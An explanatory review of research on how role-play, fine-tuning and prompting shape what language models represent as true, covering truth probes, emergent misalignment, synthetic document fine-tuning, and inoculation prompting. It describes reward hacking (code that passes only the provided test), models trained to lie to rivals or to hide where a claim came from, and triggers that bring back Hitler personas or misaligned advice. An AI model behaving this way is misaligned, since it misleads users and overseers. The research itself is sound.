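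The model also seems to represent what people in the character's time believed without representing it as true. A classifier was 95% accurate at separating falsehoods those people believed from falsehoods they rejected, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This is the closest the study comes to a marker for the frame, although the classifier could have used differences in how the two kinds of claim sounded.

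### Emergent misalignment moves the probes further

Sturgeon and colleagues compared these characters with models that showed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In this case, the examples were bad medical advice. The fine-tuned Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions unrelated to its fine-tuning, while the original model gave none.

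The largest changes in the probe scores were also for statements on topics far from medicine. Scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities, or praised the people responsible, moved 28% of the way from the average score for false statements towards the average for true ones, compared with about 1% for ordinary factual errors.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defended under challenge | Used in later reasoning |
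|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the 0.28 covers only the statements about atrocities, while the 56% and 82% in the same row cover 13 kinds of false claim, including harmless mistakes about capital cities. The misaligned model defended all 13 kinds at high rates, and the kinds it defended most were not reliably the ones whose probe scores had moved most. Its defense of false claims may therefore be partly a general habit. That habit would not extend to every statement, though, because the model defended true ones only 35% of the time.

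The 0.12 for Open Character Training is a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods, not a change in the score of the believed ones. It was measured at an earlier layer than the one used for emergent misalignment. At that later layer, the same difference was 0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. The 0.20 depends on the probe, since the original model's probe gave only 0.04. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute the 0.04 to that probe's calibration, because the difference rose to 0.39 when they kept the probe's direction but reset its scale.

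Open Character Training was also the only role-play method that seemed to weaken the model's modern knowledge. Llama trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Probe scores for truths that the character's era rejected fell too, but only when measured with a retrained probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs in kind from role-play. They suggest that the model already contains historical characters as roles, which a prompt or light fine-tuning only selects, whereas training on bad medical advice changes how the model connects harm, authority and truth. Part of their evidence is that this training greatly changed the direction separating true from false statements. The similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.97 for persona fine-tuning.

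The 0.97 comes from an earlier layer, which weakens that contrast. At the layer where emergent misalignment scored 0.58, persona fine-tuning scored 0.82 and Open Character Training scored 0.40. By this measure, the most thorough role-play training changed the model more than the bad medical advice did.

They have better evidence that the amount of training doesn't explain the result. They trained one model to play Ada Lovelace and another on bad medical advice, with about 7,000 examples each and the same settings. The relevant falsehoods moved 0.17 towards true in the Lovelace model and 0.44 in the medical-advice model. The Lovelace model defended its claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the medical-advice model. Fine-tuning a different model on insecure code also raised its scores for atrocity denial, though by less than bad medical advice did.

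Probes may track plausibility or coherence rather than truth, and Sturgeon and colleagues also report a technical problem with theirs. They trained it on plain sentences but used it on sentences in a chat format. It still separated true from false well in Llama's later layers, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at the earlier layer 30. Several of their supporting results, including the comparison with encyclopedia facts, come from layer 30, while the main results for emergent misalignment come from a later layer.

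### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They used a probe on the activations at that last word to score how factual the answer was. For each question they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, then added up the differences. The total is positive if right answers score higher overall and negative if wrong answers do.

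The researchers trained their first probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then put a short exchange before the questions. In it, a user declared that it was opposite day, and the assistant gave two wrong answers, including that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this exchange, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. A second probe, for whether an answer was ethical, also reversed.

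The probe may have learned to detect the answer that the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so this result doesn't show that Gemma had changed what it represented as true about Antarctica. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations. To do well on both, it had to use something in the activations that followed the facts even when the expected answer was false. They used this probe in their other experiments.

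They then replayed two whole conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from an earlier paper, an AI system discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, which a model wrote for the experiment, the assistant talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god.

In both cases, the stricter probe's scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. For example, after the conversation about consciousness, "Yes" tended to score as more factual than "No" for questions like "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has conscious sensations. Scores for questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

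Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. It answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly before that conversation and none correctly afterwards, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The change did spread somewhat to neighbouring subjects. Gemma's accuracy on basic questions about itself, such as whether it was a large language model, fell from 90% to 63%.

The probe also reversed when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal didn't depend on giving Gemma replies written by someone else. In another script, two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious, and the scores switched as the model moved between the two sides.

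Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In one test, the assistant wrote, at the user's request, a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and the scores for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that became conscious, and had the same name as the model reading it, produced a somewhat larger change, but it was still far smaller than the changes after the conversations.

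Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play rather than a lasting change in knowledge or belief. They agree with Sturgeon and colleagues on this, but the two groups disagree about how far a role can change the activations that a truth probe measures.

### Does it matter where the probe looks?

Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues measured the probe's output on an answer in the assistant's turn. A model playing Darwin might treat the aether differently when a user mentions it than when the model asserts it as Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their results did not change significantly when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different check.

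Von Klinski and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested probes on answers that models gave in character. Their 15 characters included a flat-earther, a follower of Ptolemy's astronomy and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They asked three models roughly 100 questions per character, and for each question they collected a false answer given in character and a correct answer from the ordinary assistant. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the main models in the two conflicting studies.

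In the first test, most existing probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. On Llama, the AUROC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

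The researchers' own probe, trained partly on prompts that demanded wrong answers, fell only from 0.98 to 0.976. It scored at least 0.90 on all three models, though it scored lowest on fictional characters. Truth therefore remained readable from the activations of both Llama and Gemma while they spoke in character during the assistant's turn.

This makes it unlikely that the disagreement comes entirely from where the readout was taken or which model was used. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single replies, while the reversals in Gemma came after conversations. Their training also resembles opposite day, since both use prompts that call for the wrong answer, so it is still unclear why the stricter opposite-day probe reversed.

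### A reversed probe can miss a truth that is still there

A simple game shows how a probe's readings can reverse while the model still represents the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. After training with rewards, one model, Gemma 2 9B, lied to the rival every time.

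A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it nearly always ranked the false value above the true one. But a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded which value was true. The original probe could not learn to distinguish the true value from the value the model ought to report, because the two are always the same in conversations with allies.

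Opposite-day training removes this ambiguity but may leave another. On opposite day, the speaker still knows the real answers and gives wrong ones for fun, so in every training conversation the true answer was also the one the speaker would privately accept. A probe could therefore have learned to detect the speaker's opinion instead of the truth, and nothing in its training would have exposed the mistake. Such a probe would reverse in the chakra conversation, where the assistant sincerely holds strange opinions.

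This would reconcile much of the evidence, but it is only a hypothesis. Retraining the stricter probe with examples in which a character is sincerely wrong, then replaying the chakra conversation, would help test it. If the new probe ranked the real facts first, the old one had probably been tracking the character's view. If the new probe's ranking also reversed, that would suggest the role had changed the model's representation of the facts more deeply.

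Jayabahu doesn't claim that all earlier reversals have this cause. In the main version of the game, the prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only have found a copy of something the model had just read. Recovering the truth with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses that information.

Work on direct instructions to lie leaves a similar gap. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two small models judged factual statements under instructions to be honest, neutral or deceptive. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% when it was told to be deceptive. Probes could predict its answer from its activations under all three instructions, and Long and colleagues infer that the model kept the facts and changed its answer late in the process.

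However, their probes learned to predict the model's answers, not the truth. If a model reliably gives the wrong answer, reversing the predicted answer gives the truth, so the result can't show whether the model keeps a separate record of the facts. The researchers also broke the activations down into features. These differed greatly between deceptive and honest instructions, especially around the middle layers, but were nearly the same for honest and neutral instructions. An instruction to lie therefore changes how a model processes a statement, but that change could represent the lie without altering the model's representation of the fact.

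### Subject matter

A role may have more influence where the model's knowledge is weaker. Many of Darwin's false beliefs conflict with modern science that appears often in a model's training data. The questions that reversed in Gemma were instead about chakras and the model's own consciousness. Gemma was less reliable on these from the start, answering 78% and 86% correctly, compared with 99% for general facts. People also reject a false statement more easily when it conflicts with something they know well.

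Questions about consciousness are also unusual because the answer depends on who "you" refers to. A script in which the assistant describes its feelings changes the apparent speaker, and "yes" may be the right answer for that speaker. The chakra conversation was meant to be less ambiguous, but it also ends with the assistant making claims about itself. Neither study tested the other's subjects. A fair comparison would replay a conversation in which Gemma gradually adopts Ptolemy's astronomy, and give Llama the chakra conversation.

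### Does a longer conversation change more?

Models change their stated views during a conversation, even when nobody has asked them to play a character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a debate, an attempt to persuade them, or a period of reading or research. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases.

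The debates resemble role-play in that the researchers told each model which side to take. In a cleaner test, models read political works of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text.

The effect didn't seem to come from a few persuasive passages. Geng and colleagues found that hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question had no consistent effect on how much the models shifted. The models' actions also changed. When a task required GPT-5 to choose between tools that implied different political or moral positions, it changed its choice in 40.6% of cases after the debates.

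These results are about opinions more than facts. A model that changes its view of a moral dilemma after hearing an argument may be responding as a reasonable person would. Geng and colleagues also didn't examine activations, so their "belief shift" is a change in what models say and choose. That change could reflect a new role, agreement with the other speaker, or something closer to a change of belief.

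Length explains only part of what happened in Gemma and Llama. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes examples in a prompt as evidence that accumulates and gradually shifts what a model believes. Llama's behavior fits this account, since it answered in character 25% of the time after ten biographical examples and about 50% after 32. Yet the average protection gap was 0.88 in both cases, so the extra examples made Llama answer in character more often without further changing the probe scores.

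In persuasion experiments with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated views likewise changed early, while actions continued to change over later rounds. Length is even harder to accept as an explanation for the two-sided argument in Gemma, where the scores followed whichever side the model was playing at the time. If the scores depended mainly on how much text favoured consciousness, they should have settled somewhere between the two sides.

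### Does an explicit frame protect the facts?

Gemma's stories were clearly fiction because the user had asked for it, but nothing marked the conversations about consciousness and chakras as fictional. Perhaps models keep pretend content apart better when the text makes the pretense clear. This idea fits the experiment in which statements about unknown places disrupted real geography more than statements about Bikini Bottom did, although familiar names could also explain that result.

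However, the stories also differed from the conversations in that the assistant describes what characters do and say, rather than making the strange claims itself, as "I". The probe may reverse only when a model adopts a point of view, whether or not there is a label. This would explain why the story about a conscious model with the reader's own name had more effect than the one about the Sun.

The results for Llama's characters don't settle whether an explicit frame protects the facts. The system prompt named the character but also told the model never to mention that it was playing a role, so the pretense was only partly explicit. The biographical examples didn't identify a character at all, and they produced a smaller protection gap than the prompt. If an explicit frame protects the facts, we should expect the opposite, but the examples also produced the character only half the time.

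A simple experiment would be to replay the chakra conversation unchanged except for an opening request to write a scene about an AI that thinks it is a god. The reversal should shrink if labeling the conversation as fiction keeps it from changing what the model represents as true, but should remain if what matters is that the model speaks as "I".

Model size alone probably doesn't explain why some models changed more than others. In the Gemma family, the 27-billion-weight version showed the largest reversals, the 12-billion version showed weaker ones, and the 4-billion version changed little. But Llama 3.3 70B is larger than all three, and playing characters barely changed its rescaled scores. Other differences between the Llama and Gemma families could contribute.

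### Does the change end with the role?

Gemma's switches during the two-sided argument suggest that the effects of a role can disappear quickly. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user told the assistant that it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its answers, and the assistant criticised them. The scores for the chakra questions moved substantially back towards the truth, but wrong answers still scored slightly higher on balance.

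The exchange also weakened the probe's separation of true and false answers to general questions, although Gemma still got about 95% of them right. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising its earlier answers may have made the model less confident. A correction can therefore reduce leakage from a role without returning the model's activations to their earlier state.

Starting a new conversation removes the chakra script, but it doesn't undo fine-tuning. The model trained on bad medical advice scored atrocity denial as closer to true without any prompt telling it to play a villain. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character prompt in place in their main tests of the fine-tuned historical characters, so we can't infer from the 62% defence rate after Open Character Training how the model would treat the same claims as an ordinary assistant.

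## What happens when a model is trained on fictional or false content?

A warning that a claim is false can work when the text is in a model's prompt but fail when the model is trained on the same text. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that conveyed a fabricated claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but repeatedly warned that it was false. The main model's answers matched the fabricated claims 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% afterwards. Training on documents without warnings produced a rate of 92.4%. When the same documents were in the prompt instead, the model correctly identified the claims as false.

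Labelling the claims as fiction also failed to stop models from learning them as true. Human readers pick up false facts from stories too, but these are mostly background details that an author might well have got right, whereas the models learned the very claims that were labelled as fiction.

The wording of the denial made a large difference. When the documents denied the claim in the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", models mostly learned that he hadn't won. Mayne and colleagues think training is biased towards representing a claim as true. A model can learn the claim together with the warning, but further training tends to undo this.

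The way models are trained suggests why the position of the denial matters. If a document warns its readers and then describes Sheeran crossing the line first, the model still has to predict the words of that description, and representing the victory as real helps it do so. If the document says he "did not win", the model has to predict the denial itself. A model that has the document in its prompt can also refer back to the warning when answering a question, but a model that was only trained on the document has no warning in its prompt to refer to.

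### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Slocum and colleagues planted the 450 °F cake and their other false claims with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a reader would want to know whether the year was still the same length.
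2. A language model plans many kinds of document set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description could answer direct questions about the claim nearly as well as one trained on more varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in indirect reasoning.

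Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent source of the claims. Training on documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all instilled beliefs about equally well. We would expect a difference if models used Cosmides and Tooby's source tags, because the purpose of tagging a claim with its source is to trust some sources less than others.

The method can also make a model bring up a planted claim where it is irrelevant. After training on documents about the supposed success of a drug for motor neurone disease, one model mentioned the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this, the researchers put a short marker at the start of each document, without training the model to produce the marker. The model still learned the claim but brought it up less often when the marker was absent.

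### Disclaimers and the instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would resist a planted belief if its training text made the falsehood obvious. They grouped the planted claims by plausibility. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, like the law of gravity. Others were false versions of recent events or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

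| Training text | What the model was told | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | This document is synthetic and false | Weaker only for the least plausible claims |
| Documents | The same, with a summary of the false parts | Weaker only for the least plausible claims |
| Chats | This information is false | Weaker only for the least plausible claims |
| Documents | This is false, but pretend that it is true | None for the least plausible claims, and some reduction for others |
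| Chats | This is false, but pretend that it is true | None for any group of claims |

More conspicuous disclaimers didn't help prevent the models from learning the false claims, not even a notice that the document came from "Makebelievistan". When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the disclaimers and identified the documents as false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they used it and learned the claims anyway.

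The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest, among these studies, to training a model through pretense. The researchers started with artificial conversations in which an assistant answered a user as though the false claim were true. For example, the assistant might tell someone designing a course for apprentice bakers that professionals bake cakes at 450 °F. At the top of each conversation, the researchers placed a system prompt that described the false world, labelled it "FALSE", and included the instruction "you must pretend as if these facts are true". After they fine-tuned the model on these conversations, they removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, and the model no longer gave the false answers.

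Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary truth-telling part alone. This resembles Leslie's rule that reasoning from decoupled content must produce decoupled conclusions, but it applies to learning. Their suggestion is only a guess about the mechanism, because the result it explains is about the model's answers and doesn't locate a role-playing part in the weights.

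Another possible explanation is that the model answered correctly after training because it had learned almost nothing from the conversations. The prompt described the false world, so the model could produce the expected answers during training by copying from the prompt, without having to change much.

The document experiments give some evidence against this. The longer disclaimer also summarised the false world and identified it as false, but it didn't stop models from believing the more plausible claims. Adding the instruction to pretend reduced belief further, so the instruction seems to have an effect beyond that of a summary and a warning. The same instruction prevented belief completely only in conversations, so the format matters too. Slocum and colleagues think that a model may be less critical of text that looks like its original training data.

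The researchers also compared prompting a model to pretend with training it to believe. When they told a model that had not been trained on a false claim to pretend the claim was true, it gave the false answer to straightforward questions. It was much worse at keeping up the pretence when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas models trained on synthetic documents mostly held to the claim.

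Even those models may retain some trace of the claim's status. The researchers found that a probe that could pick out planted falsehoods relied partly on features that were active for hypothetical scenarios. The model might therefore represent a planted claim a little like a supposition, even while defending it in an argument.

### Does the line between real and invented things move?

Training on false content can do damage beyond the planted claim. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on documents meant to give them habits such as self-promotion. Such documents often describe invented companies, people and AI models, so the training was meant to produce some belief in them. The researchers also asked the models about things unrelated to the training, including famous fictional characters and names the researchers had made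 up.

They measured this by giving the model the text "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of the next word:

*p* = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

On Qwen3-14B, the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, so the model was now slightly more likely to call him real than fictional. The score for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The average gap between the scores for real and made-up things shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

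The model's idea of what counts as "real" broadened, even though the documents never claimed that Harry Potter existed. Leslie had a similar worry about children, that pretending could broaden their idea of a cup.

Some of the drift could come from a general preference for the word "real". Real things already scored close to the maximum, so such a preference would show up mainly in the scores for fiction. Truth probes don't depend on that word, and they also showed a smaller gap between real and made-up things, down from 30 points to 10. But most of that change came from real things, whose scores fell from 76% to 60%, while scores for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Both measures suggest that the distinction became less clear, but they show the main shift in opposite directions.

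Nutter and colleagues think the training interferes with what the model learned when its developers turned it into an assistant. To test this, they trained the version of the model from before that stage and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting. With grafting, Harry Potter scored 25% instead of 55%. On five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect*, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things but planted the claims slightly less strongly.

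The marker that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each document also removed much of the drift. The average score for made-up things fell from 59% to 28%. But the models then showed less of the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the same question with more closely matched pairs. They paired each of 24 famous fictional things and 24 things they had invented with a real thing of the same type, such as the invented mineral "orrenite" with olivine. The table shows the average score for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation.

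| Version of Qwen3-8B | Famous fiction | New inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe claims in its prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 |

The middle row averages 25 models, each trained on a different claim. These models still treated Hogwarts as fictional, but they gave unfamiliar made-up things an average score of 34%, up from less than 1%. Scores for real things hardly changed. Training therefore affected famous fiction much less than it did on Qwen3-14B, perhaps because the two groups trained on different kinds of documents. Familiarity may also keep a fictional name from being treated as real, as it seemed to when models read about Bikini Bottom and Norminsk.

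### Making a model believe its prompt

The last row of that table comes from an attempt to do almost the opposite of quarantine. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They put many false claims in the tag, one at a time, and trained the model to continue each prompt with a document written as if the claim were true. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

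The researchers counted the model as believing a new claim only if it answered as if the claim were true and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. One trained model read in the tag that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995. While calculating the company's age, it wrote that it "remembered" this.

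The researchers also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a given layer's activations would lead the model to produce. In the original model, words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output after false claims in the tag but hardly ever after true ones. In the trained model, they were about equally rare after both. Training also made these words rarer for false statements elsewhere in the prompt.

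These beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim. After the user objected twice, the trained model still held a false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with fewer than 1% for the original model. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time but usually cited the prompt, which looks more like following an instruction than believing the claims. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded some models during training for not mentioning the tag, and they warn that this could have taught the models to hide where the claim came from without making them believe it more deeply.

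Both this experiment and the pretend training put a false claim in the system prompt. The model learned to treat the claim as knowledge in this experiment, but kept it out of its later answers in the pretend training. So a claim's position in the prompt doesn't determine whether a model believes it. The surrounding text matters, and so does what the model has learned to do with that kind of text.

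### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples that teach something useful along with something they don't want. In October 2025, two groups proposed the same remedy, which they called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they remove the instruction afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally learn both habits, but when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English while still often using capitals. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training similarly prevented most emergent misalignment.

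Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programs that cheated by passing only the test provided. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote correct code more often. In most of their experiments, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also reduced it more when used in the training prompts.

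Tan and colleagues attribute this to the prompt making the training answers less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers likely, training on them changes the model less, so it is less likely to speak Spanish in response to other prompts. Consistent with this, instructions that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour had little effect.

In one of their experiments, an invented character served the same purpose as the instruction. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals under the prompt "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals much more readily than Spanish, as if the Spanish belonged to Bob. A second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less effective at keeping the model from learning to use capitals, so a persona doesn't reliably prevent a model from learning the traits that fit it.

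The same explanation could cover the instruction to pretend, which leads the model to expect false answers. But it doesn't explain why the longer disclaimer failed, since that also told the model what the document would claim. One difference is that the disclaimer described the text, while the instruction to pretend and the inoculation prompts told the model how to behave. Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model from learning to flatter users, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did much worse.

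### A quarantine or a learned condition?

Inoculated models can still produce the behaviour that the inoculation was meant to contain. This isn't necessarily leakage, because a model that acts maliciously when told to be malicious is following the prompt, much as a child who has finished a pretend tea party can start another. The behaviour is more troubling when it returns in a context that doesn't call for it. For example, Tan and colleagues found that after inoculation, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

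In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested an inoculation that was explicitly about role-play. Their training data included 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. When trained without the inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 31% of the time when later questions used the same format. The researchers then trained it again with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

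The inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs. In those runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler when it had no system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the training prompt was restored. However, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made the model claim to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers in some runs. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had the same effect to a lesser extent in many runs, even though it is an instruction to do the opposite.

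A child who hears "we're not playing tea party" shouldn't start pouring imaginary tea, and a model whose prompt rules out role-play shouldn't adopt the character. But these models had learned to adopt the character based partly on how closely a prompt resembled the training prompt. This can keep the behaviour out of most ordinary conversations but still trigger it when a harmless prompt shares a few words with the training prompt.

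Similarity in a model's activations can predict whether a prompt will bring back trained behavior better than similarity in wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. After training, a small Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They then tried many other prompts and compared the activations each one produced with those from training. The closer the activations were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts.

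The difference was much larger for models trained to write in capitals, with a correlation of 0.90 for activations and a slightly negative one for text. Kwon and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the similarity causes the behaviour to return. If it does, the boundary depends on how the model interprets a prompt, as a quarantine should, but the model may treat alike two prompts that a person would see as quite different.

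One way to avoid accidental triggers is to build the frame around something ordinary prompts never contain. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and gave it a meaning through synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave for research purposes in a "quarantine" context but behave well elsewhere. The researchers then trained the model to give risky advice under a prompt that placed it in the quarantine context.

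Outside the context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same prompts but not on the documents, so the documents helped confine the risky advice to the context. However, risky advice still appeared outside the context when a prompt resembled the training prompts, even without the new token. The method also worked less consistently in smaller and larger models of the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice.

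Other changes to training can narrow the conditions under which a model shows a learned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When the model trained on answers it had written itself, harmless prompts and prompts that asked for the opposite no longer produced misaligned answers, but the exact training prompt still did 11.6% of the time. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports less leakage of unwanted behaviour when a small part of the training data shows only the desired behaviour, under varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted one.

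The pretend-trained models need the same kind of test, because they gave their correct answers after the researchers had removed the prompt entirely. Someone could ask one about cakes after the instruction "Never pretend that false facts are true", or during a conversation about writing a play. If it recommended 450 °F for a real oven in either case, the training would have taught it another condition for giving the false answer. If it gave that temperature only to a baker in the play, and 350 °F to anyone with a cake to bake, that would be much better evidence that the false fact was quarantined.

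## Is there a pretender behind a language model's characters?

A child who pretends that an empty cup is full still believes that it is empty, and quarantine protects that belief. A language model's assistant, which answers when nobody has asked for a character, is itself a persona that developers create by training a text predictor to write one character's side of a conversation. A model that plays Aristotle may therefore only have swapped one character for another, and then it isn't clear whose beliefs a quarantine would protect. Von Klinski and colleagues assumed that the assistant is the counterpart to the child when they took its ordinary answers as the model's own beliefs.

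### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model that continues a script. Before the user's first message, the operator adds a description of a helpful AI assistant and some sample conversation. The model predicts what would come next, which reads like something the assistant would say. Each new message adds to the script and can override the opening description. If the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model may begin to write the part of the rejected lover, because its training text contains so many such characters.

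Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model never commits to one character, unlike an actor who has studied a part. Their example is a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the model generate its last reply again, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have settled on either one at the start. They think characters work the same way. At any point many of them fit the conversation so far, and each reply rules some out.

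In Shanahan and colleagues' account, the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. A user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has found another character, not a real self behind the assistant. They call this "role-play all the way down". The term is a little confusing because their account has no pretender. Langland-Hassan's definition of pretense requires someone who disbelieves part of what they are pretending, and in this account nobody does.

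Shanahan and colleagues treat even honest mistakes as a kind of role-play. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it tells a user that France are the champions. A person who said this would have a false belief, but they say the model is playing someone who was well informed as of 2018. If so, a false line spoken as Aristotle and a false answer given as the assistant have the same explanation, and the model has no beliefs that the Aristotle line could affect.

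The game of 20 questions supports a weaker conclusion. It shows that the model had not chosen an object, but a user who regenerates the answer to "What is the capital of France?" should get Paris nearly every time, because the model learned that fact in training, whichever character reports it. A model could therefore have no fixed character and still have a fairly fixed store of facts. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about models before fine-tuning, and they noted that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Models that reason at length before answering can now do this.

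### The assistant as a character with beliefs

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also treat the assistant as a character, but they give it more substance. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They think that a model learning to predict text also learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the model itself, but they consider it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a novel.

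One way to predict what training will do is to ask what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt. On this view, training on that answer should make the Assistant more like that character. Somebody who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code could produce emergent misalignment. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same answer suggests only that the character is willing to follow instructions, which would explain why inoculation prompting works.

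Marks and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. The comparison needs a child who is distinct from the bully, and in their account the Assistant can be that child. Just as a character in a novel can act in a play, the Assistant could be the pretender when a model plays Aristotle, even if the model simulates the Assistant too.

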